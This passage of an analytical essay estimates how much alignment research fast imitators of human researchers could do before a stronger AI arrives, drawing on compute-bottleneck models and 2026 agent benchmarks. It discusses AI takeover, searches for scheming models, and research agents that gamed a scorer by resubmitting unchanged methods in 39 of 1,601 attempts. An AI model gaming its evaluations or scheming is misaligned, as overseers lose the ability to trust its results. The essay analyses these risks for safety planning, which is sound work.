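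The commenter who doubted that Cohen's imitators would come in time argued that developers can produce an AGI with a crude training method and a lot of computing power, and that the AGI can then work out for itself which facts about people matter to its goals. An imitator has to learn human behavior directly with the crude method, including quirks that are irrelevant to research, because nobody knows which ones it could safely leave out. The commenter also said that programs trained by reinforcement learning have tended to reach human level in multiplayer video games before imitators of human players do.

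Cohen replied that an AI trying to take over the world would also have to predict people well, since they would try to stop it. He thought that if learning to predict people takes h training steps, the AI would need h + d steps to take over, with d much smaller than h. He also thought small errors about human values would be tolerable in an imitator, because complete indifference to human life would be a very large error. The commenter still suspected that an AI could kill everyone without understanding human strategy especially well.

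The dispute is about whether there would be any interim between the first usable imitator and a stronger system. If the stronger system arrives first, the interim is zero, and so are the research-years and serial years, no matter how many copies could run or how fast. Cohen's own estimate doesn't imply a long interim, because if d is small, imitators come first by only a narrow margin, plus whatever lead the careful developer has over the others.

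Cohen also described a safer imitator that keeps the real people on call. Whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount from seeing their response, it hands them the keyboard. This costs time. If a copy with a speed-up of s needs the person for a fraction f of its work, its actual speed-up is

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

At s = 25, needing Bob for 1 percent of the work lowers the speed-up to 20, and needing him for 10 percent lowers it to about 7. Many copies would also have to share Bob, who can supply only half a research-year of answers in six months. If they needed him for 1 percent of the work, all the copies together could do only 50 research-years in that time, unless one answer served many of them. The copies would need him most often on unfamiliar problems, which are the ones most important to the plan.

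### How closely models copy particular people

Researchers have tested fidelity mainly with "digital twins", which are language models that try to answer questions as one particular person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that giving a model rich data about an individual made its answers only modestly more accurate than giving it no personal data, and not significantly more accurate than giving it demographic facts such as age and sex. The twins' average answer differed significantly from that of the real people on 105 of 164 measures, and the twins varied less among themselves than the people did.

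*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires. Models often achieved a low average error by staying close to typical answers. A low average error can therefore hide poor imitation of people who are far from average. GPT-4 did better than the other models, but only for some traits.

Better data may help, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) recommends survey panels that question the same people for years and collect hundreds of answers from each. But the paper still describes every twin as a lossy representation and aims for behaviour that a similar person might have shown. That standard is reasonable for market research, but a developer who chose Bob for his honesty needs the imitation to act as Bob himself would.

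These results are weak evidence about imitators of researchers. Most of the twins were general-purpose models with some personal data in the prompt, and nobody had trained them on everything that one scientist wrote and did. Matching a person's opinions and personality scores is also different from matching their research skill. Even so, agents can now finish a week of technical work while twins struggle to answer a questionnaire as a particular person would, which is roughly the order Yudkowsky predicted.

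The tendency towards the average would also weaken the plan to imitate twenty different researchers in the hope that one might find a short path to a solution. If all twenty imitations drifted towards the same typical researcher, they would mostly follow the same path.

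## How far compute, experiments and coordination hold back faster researchers

A copy of Bob that stays faithful for decades can still lose most of its speed advantage to waiting. If a copy running 50 times faster than a human needs the result of a three-week training run, it still waits three weeks, in which it could have done almost three years of work. The supply formulas left out this clock-bound work, meaning work that faster thinking doesn't shorten. They also counted every copy in full and assumed that the copies would have enough chips for any experiment they wanted.

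### Waiting for the clock

Suppose a project would take a human researcher T years, and a share f of that time is clock-bound. A copy with a speed-up of s finishes it in

time = T × [(1 − f)/s + f]

If 10 percent of one of Soares's 25-year chunks is clock-bound, a copy with a speed-up of 50 needs 25 × (0.9/50 + 0.1) = 2.95 years. A faster copy shortens only the other 90 percent, so no speed-up can bring the total below 2.5 years.

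Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to scientific progress. In the paper's example, making 40 percent of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole job by only about 65 percent. The table shows how long a 25-year chunk of work would take.

| Clock-bound share | Speed-up 25 | Speed-up 50 | Speed-up 450 | Unlimited speed |
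|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 6 months | 20 days | no time |
| 1 percent | 15 months | 9 months | 3.7 months | 3 months |
| 10 percent | 3.4 years | 2.95 years | 2.55 years | 2.5 years |
| 50 percent | 13 years | 12.75 years | 12.5 years | 12.5 years |

For 25 years of research to fit into a six-month interim, at most 2 percent of it can be clock-bound, meaning that faster thinking doesn't shorten it. That limit assumes the copies think infinitely fast. At a speed-up of 50, none of the research can be clock-bound, because 25 years of thinking would already take the full six months.

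Clock-bound work also makes it less attractive to run fewer, faster copies. If a tenth of the work is clock-bound, a copy with a speed-up of 50 completes 4.2 serial years in six months, and one with a speed-up of 450 completes 4.9. By Steinhardt's rule, moving to the faster copies would cut the developer's total research-years by two thirds.

Nobody has measured f for alignment research. The waiting time in human projects probably overstates it, because people often start long experiments when shorter ones would do. Fast researchers could reduce the delay by running smaller experiments and stopping hopeless ones early, but they could not remove it entirely. As Trammell points out, some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a developer carry out more runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

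### What an extra copy adds

Research output usually grows less than in proportion to the number of researchers, because they duplicate work and have to keep one another informed. Economists often model this parallelization penalty by counting N researchers as N^λ, with λ below 1. Having 50 times as many researchers then counts as having about 3.2 times as many if λ is 0.3, and about 15 times as many if λ is 0.7.

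*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for technological progress in the whole economy. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant said 0.4 was about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and thought the figure came from studies of software engineering.

The penalty applies to the number of copies but not to their speed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people now work on alignment. The next table shows how many years of work by those 1,000 people the copies could do in six months if none of that work took a fixed amount of real time.

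| Case | Copies | Speed-up | No penalty | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,000 | 2.5 | 25 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| Middle | 200,000 | 25 | 2,500 years | 510 years | 61 years |
| High | 1,000,000 | 50 | 25,000 years | 3,100 years | 200 years |
| High, with copies traded for speed | 37,000 | 450 | 8,300 years | 2,800 years | 660 years |

At an exponent of 0.3, the middle case falls from 2,500 years to 61, which is still a lot for half a year. The low case falls to 3 years.

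Under Steinhardt's rule, dividing the number of copies by k³ lets each copy run k² times as fast. If output scales with the number of copies raised to the power λ, this trade multiplies output by k^(2 − 3λ). It therefore raises output whenever λ is below two thirds, provided little of the work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. The trade reduces output if working in parallel carries no penalty (λ = 1), but can more than triple it at λ = 0.3.

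A single exponent may overstate how much very large fleets of AI researchers would speed up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a growing population of AI researchers could take on the most divisible tasks first, so that later additions would contribute less and less. Some work also has a limit on how much faster it can get. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which agents can divide up 80 percent of the work, and coordination reduces their efficiency by a fifth. Two agents finish 1.43 times as fast as one, eight finish 3.08 times as fast, and sixteen 3.81 times. No number of agents could finish more than five times as fast, because a fifth of the review can't be divided.

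### Teams of present agents

Most tests of AI research teams have used only a few agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks. On a programming-contest problem, their average best score was 21 percent higher. On the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small language model, they did no better than one agent.

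Letting the agents communicate raised scores by 13 percent on one task and slightly lowered them on the contest problem. The teams still stopped improving after a while. On one task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their past sessions finished 15 percent ahead of agents that worked separately and kept theirs. This weakly supports Soares's idea that fields need fresh minds, since the tasks were small and the agents were not imitations of people.

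How agents organise their work also affects their results. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared agents that explored separately with teams of agents that shared their experience and had specialised research roles. In all seven comparisons, the teams wrote programs for AI chips that took less time to run, by 2 to 28 percent. But in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent that could launch several training jobs at once spent its time fixing coordination failures and got worse results than when it ran the jobs in sequence.

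*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of research agents in which the key quantity is

log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

where t is clock time, N is the number of agents, and β and γ are fitted constants. With many agents, each doubling of N adds about the same amount to this quantity, so going from 100,000 agents to 200,000 adds no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. The researchers picked a formula with diminishing returns before they fitted it, however, so the fit is poor evidence about fleets much larger than those they tested.

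According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks and found that scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns. A group of around 10,000 OpenAI agents, running at the same time, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it isn't clear how much using so many agents helped.

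All of these agents learned much of their skill through reinforcement learning, usually on tasks they did alone. Imitators of researchers used to working in teams might coordinate better.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell objects to the usual models because they let progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds.

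He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the models, meaning whatever lets people or AIs divide work, coordinate it and put the results together. A simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once would be one example, and software for running teams of AI agents is another. In simplified form,

useful research effort = the smaller of (effort available) and (effort that present tools can coordinate)

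Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, describe a mathematical model that combines research effort with the current quality of software so that a huge increase in effort can't immediately produce a huge improvement. They agree that ordinary models lack such a limit, and write that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

Progress after automation depends on how quickly coordination tools improve. If they keep pace with the supply of AI researchers, the usual models' forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still becomes explosive, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising.

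In a six-month interim, the initial ceiling probably matters more than its long-term growth. If present tools can coordinate only 10,000 copies on a problem, the middle case would have 190,000 left over for other problems. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records. He also thinks raising it further is a research problem with the same limits as any other.

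He says the size of these effects has barely been studied, and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much progress each population made in a fixed period. They could then see at what size extra agents mostly duplicated work, and whether better coordination tools raised that number. The period is fixed because improvements get harder to find as research goes on, and that slowdown could otherwise be mistaken for a loss from working in parallel. Anthropic's test with up to a hundred agents comes close to this, but the middle case has 2,000 times as many copies.

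Trammell has also suggested checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT work independently of one another. If they do, people could have found them all at the same time, but if each works well only in combination with the earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order. The same check on past alignment methods would provide some evidence on whether the empirical part of the field, at least, contains Soares's long chains.

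### Three imagined companies

*Slow corporations*, which Greenblatt wrote with help from Eli Lifland, compares three imaginary AI companies to estimate the combined effect of more, faster and better researchers when computing power stays fixed.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
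| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | typical mix at a fast-growing AI company | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power used | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp stands in for a real company whose AI researchers do 50 years of work in one calendar year. It has fewer chips for a longer time, to keep total computing power equal.

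Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by 50 again, with an even larger increase in staff, so he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

Greenblatt has the staff grow fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second to allow for a parallelization penalty that gets worse as companies grow. The two increases are worth about the same if the exponent is 0.7 up to 4,000 people and 0.3 beyond that, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

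Even his best guess is well below 50 times the normal pace. One of Soares's 25-year chunks would take 15 months at 20 times the normal pace, and two and a half years at 10 times. But these figures are for AI research that depends heavily on experiments, and theoretical work could go faster.

The argument requires the gain from speeding researchers up to be similar to the loss from slowing them down. Greenblatt defends this by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. If they went through the same exercise, they would find it hard to judge the gain from reaching human speed. He sees no reason to expect the next step up to be very different from that one, unless humans happen to work at just the speed where more speed stops helping.

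A commenter replied that companies adapt to their mix of labour and computing power. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no established way of using them. If labour had always been that scarce, its staff would have automated far more of their experiments and designed large training runs to finish in a day. SlowCorp therefore does badly partly because it has had no time to adjust, whereas AutomatedCorp would have decades of thinking time to do so. This makes the first step look more valuable than it should. The commenter had no idea how much progress a well-adapted SlowCorp would make, which undermines the guess on which the whole argument depends.

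Another commenter thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand AI research groups might reach the same 20 insights 50 times each.

The comparison also leaves out work that needs a minimum amount of calendar time. AutomatedCorp could in principle spend five of its 50 years on one training run with 50,000 chips. A real company would have to finish the same run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, and it may not be possible to split the run across that many. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore this difference, so any training run that can't be shortened this way would further reduce his figure of 10 or 20.

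### Whether small experiments are enough

Greenblatt argues that computing power doesn't set a hard limit on research progress. The amount available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. Researchers kept making progress across this whole range, so research can't depend on one narrow ratio of labour to computing power.

One critic answered that the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that their number has not grown in the same way. The largest runs grew along with the supply of chips, so each of these experiments also became more expensive. If they limit progress, we can't tell from history how fast it would be with a thousand times as much labour but the same number of such experiments.

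Greenblatt replied, with low confidence, that this would require lessons from smaller experiments to stop applying very quickly as models grow. He also suggested that automated researchers could aim for a smaller model, optimising a training run of about 10^25 operations, a thousandth of the largest run the company could do, and doing many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might soon make up.

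The critic doubted that researchers could have invented training from human feedback, tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Models that small may be unable to learn these skills, in which case researchers would learn nothing from the experiments. Another commenter said that many ideas that look promising in small models fail in large ones, and guessed that developers usually test new methods at no less than a hundredth of the final scale.

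Small experiments can miss improvements that matter in large models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, is one clear example. It had little visible benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019, but according to Epoch AI it became crucial once models were large enough for memory to matter. Other methods did carry over, including the transformer design itself, so small experiments are still useful. But a developer would want to know which findings carry over before relying on them, and learning this takes some large experiments.

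### How well labour replaces computing power

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and α sets the weight of computing power. ρ determines whether there is a limit to how much adding labour alone can speed up progress. When ρ is below zero, progress can never become more than α^(1/ρ) times as fast as before. At ρ = 0 there is no limit. The table sets α to one half, as Forethought does, and shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour.

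| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | no limit |

Epoch AI earlier illustrated the problem with a value from American manufacturing, equivalent to ρ = −0.4. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought thinks values for AI research are higher, most likely between −0.2 and 0. Its earlier report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assumed 0.

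One reason is that the economic studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, so applying their results to a thousandfold change is a large extrapolation. They also measure the effect of adding workers, and give little evidence about faster or smarter ones. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks, while human firms take years. It also finds the lower ceilings hard to believe, because researchers could get more out of experiments in so many ways, such as designing them better or optimising every part of the software.

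Forethought also argues that a shortage of near-frontier experiments can't be the decisive constraint. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible worldwide, yet algorithms kept improving. This argument is less convincing for individual companies. A leading lab that raised its spending a hundredfold could make its largest model and its experiments a hundred times as big and still run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

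Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted towards more chips per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing power. This gives an elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, labour can readily replace computing power, and if it is 0, more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

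The estimated elasticity is 2.58 when computing power is measured directly, but −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, when the number of near-frontier experiments is used instead. The same data therefore support either Greenblatt or his critic, depending on whether one thinks researchers run short of computing power or of near-frontier experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and for most companies they had no separate figures for computing power used for research. They assumed that each company always used a third as much for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

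Ho and Whitfill take a middle position as their baseline. They estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on computing power and a third on people. If ρ is 0 and these shares reflect how much each input contributes, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. The same assumptions also cut the returns to automated research by a factor of three, which in all of their estimates is enough to stop AI progress from continually accelerating itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, they find that bottlenecks don't prevent continued acceleration if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. In their simulation, though, the explosion takes up to six years, and a short interim would end well before then.

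Greenblatt's lower estimate, the Cobb–Douglas calculation from Ho and Whitfill's shares, and Forethought's lowest plausible ρ all give a factor of about 10. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the thousandfold increase in labour is a round number. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp if one counts both speed and staff and ignores the penalty for large teams.

Scarce computing power would also slow research into more capable AI, which could delay the first stronger systems. Imitators working on alignment might then gain from the shortage if their work needed fewer experiments than that research did.

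### Chips for thinking and chips for experiments

Copies run on the same kind of chips that experiments need. In *Slow corporations*, AutomatedCorp's real counterpart has 8 million H100s left for experiments once its researchers are running. Those researchers complete 10 million research-years in a calendar year, so each research-year gets 0.8 H100-years of experiments, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. With about 3,000 times less computing power for experiments per year of work, the automated researchers would have to choose their experiments much more carefully.

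The best way to divide the chips depends on the work. If ρ is 0 and labour contributes a share a to progress, the developer gets the most progress by using a share a of its chips to run copies. With Ho and Whitfill's shares, that is a third. Using a fifth would reduce output by only about 5 percent, so the split doesn't need to be exact. With a parallelization penalty, the best share for running copies would be smaller. For work that needs almost no experiments, it would be close to 100 percent.

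Developers have already begun to shift chips from experiments to AI workers. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Better judgement about which experiments to run can make up for some of the shortage. *TasteVal* (2026) argues that as AI systems get better at choosing experiments, each unit of computing power spent on them produces more research progress. An imitator would choose only as well as the person it copied, but would have much more time to think before each experiment. One commenter on *Slow corporations* suspected that the returns to this extra thinking fall off steeply.

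A developer would also need to know when another copy is worth the chips it occupies. METR (2026) has proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more for the money than AI agents do, counting the costs of tokens, experiments and human labour together. Its first example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1 percent of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A similar calculation for an alignment task could compare spending on more imitators with spending on more experiments.

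### Which alignment work needs large experiments

Most of these models describe research that makes AI more capable. Alignment research ranges from theory that needs only a few chips beyond those running the copies to experiments as large as any a company conducts.

Conceptual research is the least affected, since f is close to zero and most of the available chips can run copies. It would keep almost all of the 12.5 serial years in the middle case. This work is limited by the length of its chains of reasoning and, if many copies work on it, by the difficulty of combining their findings.

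Some useful alignment experiments need little computing power. For example, the agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied worked on small open models. Studying the inner workings of a finished model doesn't require retraining it, and many copies of an imitator can examine different parts at the same time. If a typical experiment takes an hour, one copy can run more than 4,000 in sequence in six months.

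Training new models from scratch takes longer. *Slow corporations* supposes that by the time research is fully automated, better algorithms will let a company train a model about as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s. The 8 million chips left over for experiments could then do 80,000 of these runs at once, or about two million in six months. That would be plenty to compare many training methods and see which produce deception. But if each run had to build on the result of the last, the company could fit only 26 into the same six months, unless it spread each run over more chips.

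Experiments that need models near the frontier are the hardest to fit into the interim. They include the repeated training runs that Carlsmith thought a search for schemers might require. If a full-sized run takes three months, there is time for only two in sequence, and an experiment a hundredth of that size might miss behaviour that appears only in larger models. The history of multi-query attention is a reason to take that risk seriously, but it concerns efficiency, and nobody yet knows whether dangerous goals depend on scale in the same way.

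Checking the imitators can also take a long time. To see whether a copy running at 25 times human speed stays faithful for ten years of its own time, a developer has to run it for almost five months. The developer could start the test on the first day and let other copies work while it runs, but would have to decide how far to trust their results before the test finished.

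## What AI researchers have achieved in tests, and how well their work can be judged

AI agents now do some research, so developers already have to decide how far to trust it. In tests during 2026, agents did very well when a computer could score their results, and much worse when someone had to judge them. All the leading agents in these tests get part of their skill from reinforcement learning, so their scores are weak evidence of how good an imitator of Bob would be. But research would be about as hard to judge whoever had done it.

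### Ten faults with scores attached

Chen and colleagues chose ten faults that public tests can measure, including flattery, deception and making things up. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what the others had tried, write down a new training method, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then measured how much the method had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Agents could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

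The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they still worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. On each of the seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150. People would probably have done better if they could have run 150 experiments.

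Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents either. Thirty such runs did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. However, people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, and Cotton-Barratt would count those decisions as the conceptual part of the work.

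Another experiment resembles the optimists' plan to align only the next system. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore do much of the measurable alignment work on a stronger one, at least when the gap is small and the stronger model has already had some alignment training. However, the score would not reflect faults that nobody had thought to measure.

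The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of those cases, they resubmitted an unchanged method to see if random variation would raise its score. An imitator should do this only if the person it imitates would.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* tests how well a researcher chooses experiments and learns from them when someone else writes the code. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data, each with 40 hours of computing on one H100. The model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same tasks in the same way. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

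Claude Opus 5.5 matched experts' scores using 2.3 times less computing (95 percent interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its runs cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. This kind of efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025.

The experiments ran one after another on a single chip, so using less computing also saved calendar time. Better choices could therefore shorten even the clock-bound part of research. If a researcher needs m times less experimental time, the earlier formula for a project of T years becomes

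time = T × [(1 − f)/s + f/m]

One of Soares's 25-year chunks would take 2.95 years at a speed-up of 50 if 10 percent of it is clock-bound. With m = 2.3, it would take about a year and a half.

An imitator of the best expert would start with m = 1 and could improve on it only by thinking longer before each experiment. *TasteVal* tested something similar by making an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for results. This cut the computing the model needed by a factor of 1.38, which would bring the 25-year chunk down to about 2.3 years. The interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

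Every task came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. On four tasks, the experimenters hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts also never attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden, and the model might have compared better with them if they had.

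An automated search for original ideas found none in 540 of the models' final submissions, all of which tuned, combined or modified published methods. None of the experts' submissions contained a wholly new component either. The tasks apparently didn't call for one, so the test can't show whether models are less inventive than people. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, was less careful and rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A model that faithfully imitates a careful experimenter should also have the habit of checking.

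### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to maximise. The questions were the central ones from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model had changed in character. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model usage and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

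They clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including large literature reviews, repairs to faulty computing setups and hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data and settled for weaker ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but committed to an approach after five.

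An AI reviewer built into the setup gave the agents many of the same objections that the authors raised, and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This failing would seriously weaken a plan that depends on long chains of thought. A researcher who only adds caveats to a failed theory gains little from extra serial years, and Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same central flaws. An imitator of someone who knows when to abandon an idea should also know when to do so, provided the developer's recordings show that person abandoning ideas, since published papers usually leave out failed attempts.

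Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading a machine's work. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, as they acknowledge. A second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

Newer models might do better. On *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, while Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient. Findings about language models also go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings and found that 44 percent had largely disappeared in newer models.

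### Recognising a good idea

Leike proposed compensating for poor research taste by having models try many things and keep the interesting results, which requires a judge who can recognise them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good AI safety proposals from bad ones.

A model wrote 135 research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

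Other researchers' scores matched these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time, give or take about 10 points, and the other models did no better than chance. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to.

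The human figure of 77 percent applies only to choices that at least one expert found clear. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal, but they also disagreed about which techniques would work and how much importance, novelty and ease should count. They had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures only researchers' preferences, as nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

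Even 77 percent accuracy is low for finding one good result among many. Suppose 128 teams of copies each produce a solution, and a judge compares the solutions two at a time in a knockout contest. The best solution has to win seven comparisons, so a judge who is right 77 percent of the time would pick it with a probability of 0.77⁷, or 16 percent. At 60 percent accuracy, the probability would be 3 percent. A working solution may be easier to recognize than a good proposal, though, so the judge's accuracy could be higher.

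A developer could also ask more judges. If 101 judges are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But 101 copies of one judge would mostly make the same mistakes, so their majority vote would be little better than a single judge's.

Studies of other fields disagree about which part of research taste models lack. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the work of four research communities in computer science. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a community was working on, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political economy. The newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed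 to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* is the closest of these studies to a test of imitation, because it scores agents on how closely their proposals match what a community of researchers later does. This measure could penalise a good idea that everyone else had missed, but in blinded reviews, experts gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that matched no human paper. The agents fell well short of the human communities, but their developers had not trained them to imitate any of these researchers.

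### A wrong verdict without sabotage

Choosing a poor project wastes some of the copies' time, but wrongly concluding that a stronger system is safe could be catastrophic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that developers could make this mistake even if none of their AI researchers was trying to deceive them.

Nobody can directly measure how likely the next system is to be scheming, because it isn't safe to put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to test weaker models, question the system in artificial situations or examine its internal workings, and then judge what the results mean for the real case. According to the paper, people systematically get some judgements of this kind wrong. An agent that learns from their approval will make the same errors, and the people reviewing its work won't notice them.

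Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could keep testing their ideas, but the paper raises the same concern as Yudkowsky and Soares, that alignment researchers can't do this safely.

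Correct studies can also add up to a wrong verdict. The paper imagines ten studies that each suggest the next system isn't scheming, all of which rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Let c be the chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes every study find nothing, and let e be the chance that a study would miss a scheming system if the theory is right. Suppose the studies always clear a harmless system. After n studies that find nothing,

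odds of scheming = original odds × [c + (1 − c) × eⁿ]

Suppose the original chance of scheming was 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) and each study would miss a schemer half the time. If the theory is certainly right (c = 0), ten reassuring studies reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,100. If there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, they reduce it only to about 1 in 41. A thousand more studies of the same kind by the copies would leave it at about 1 in 41, so reducing it further requires testing the theory itself.

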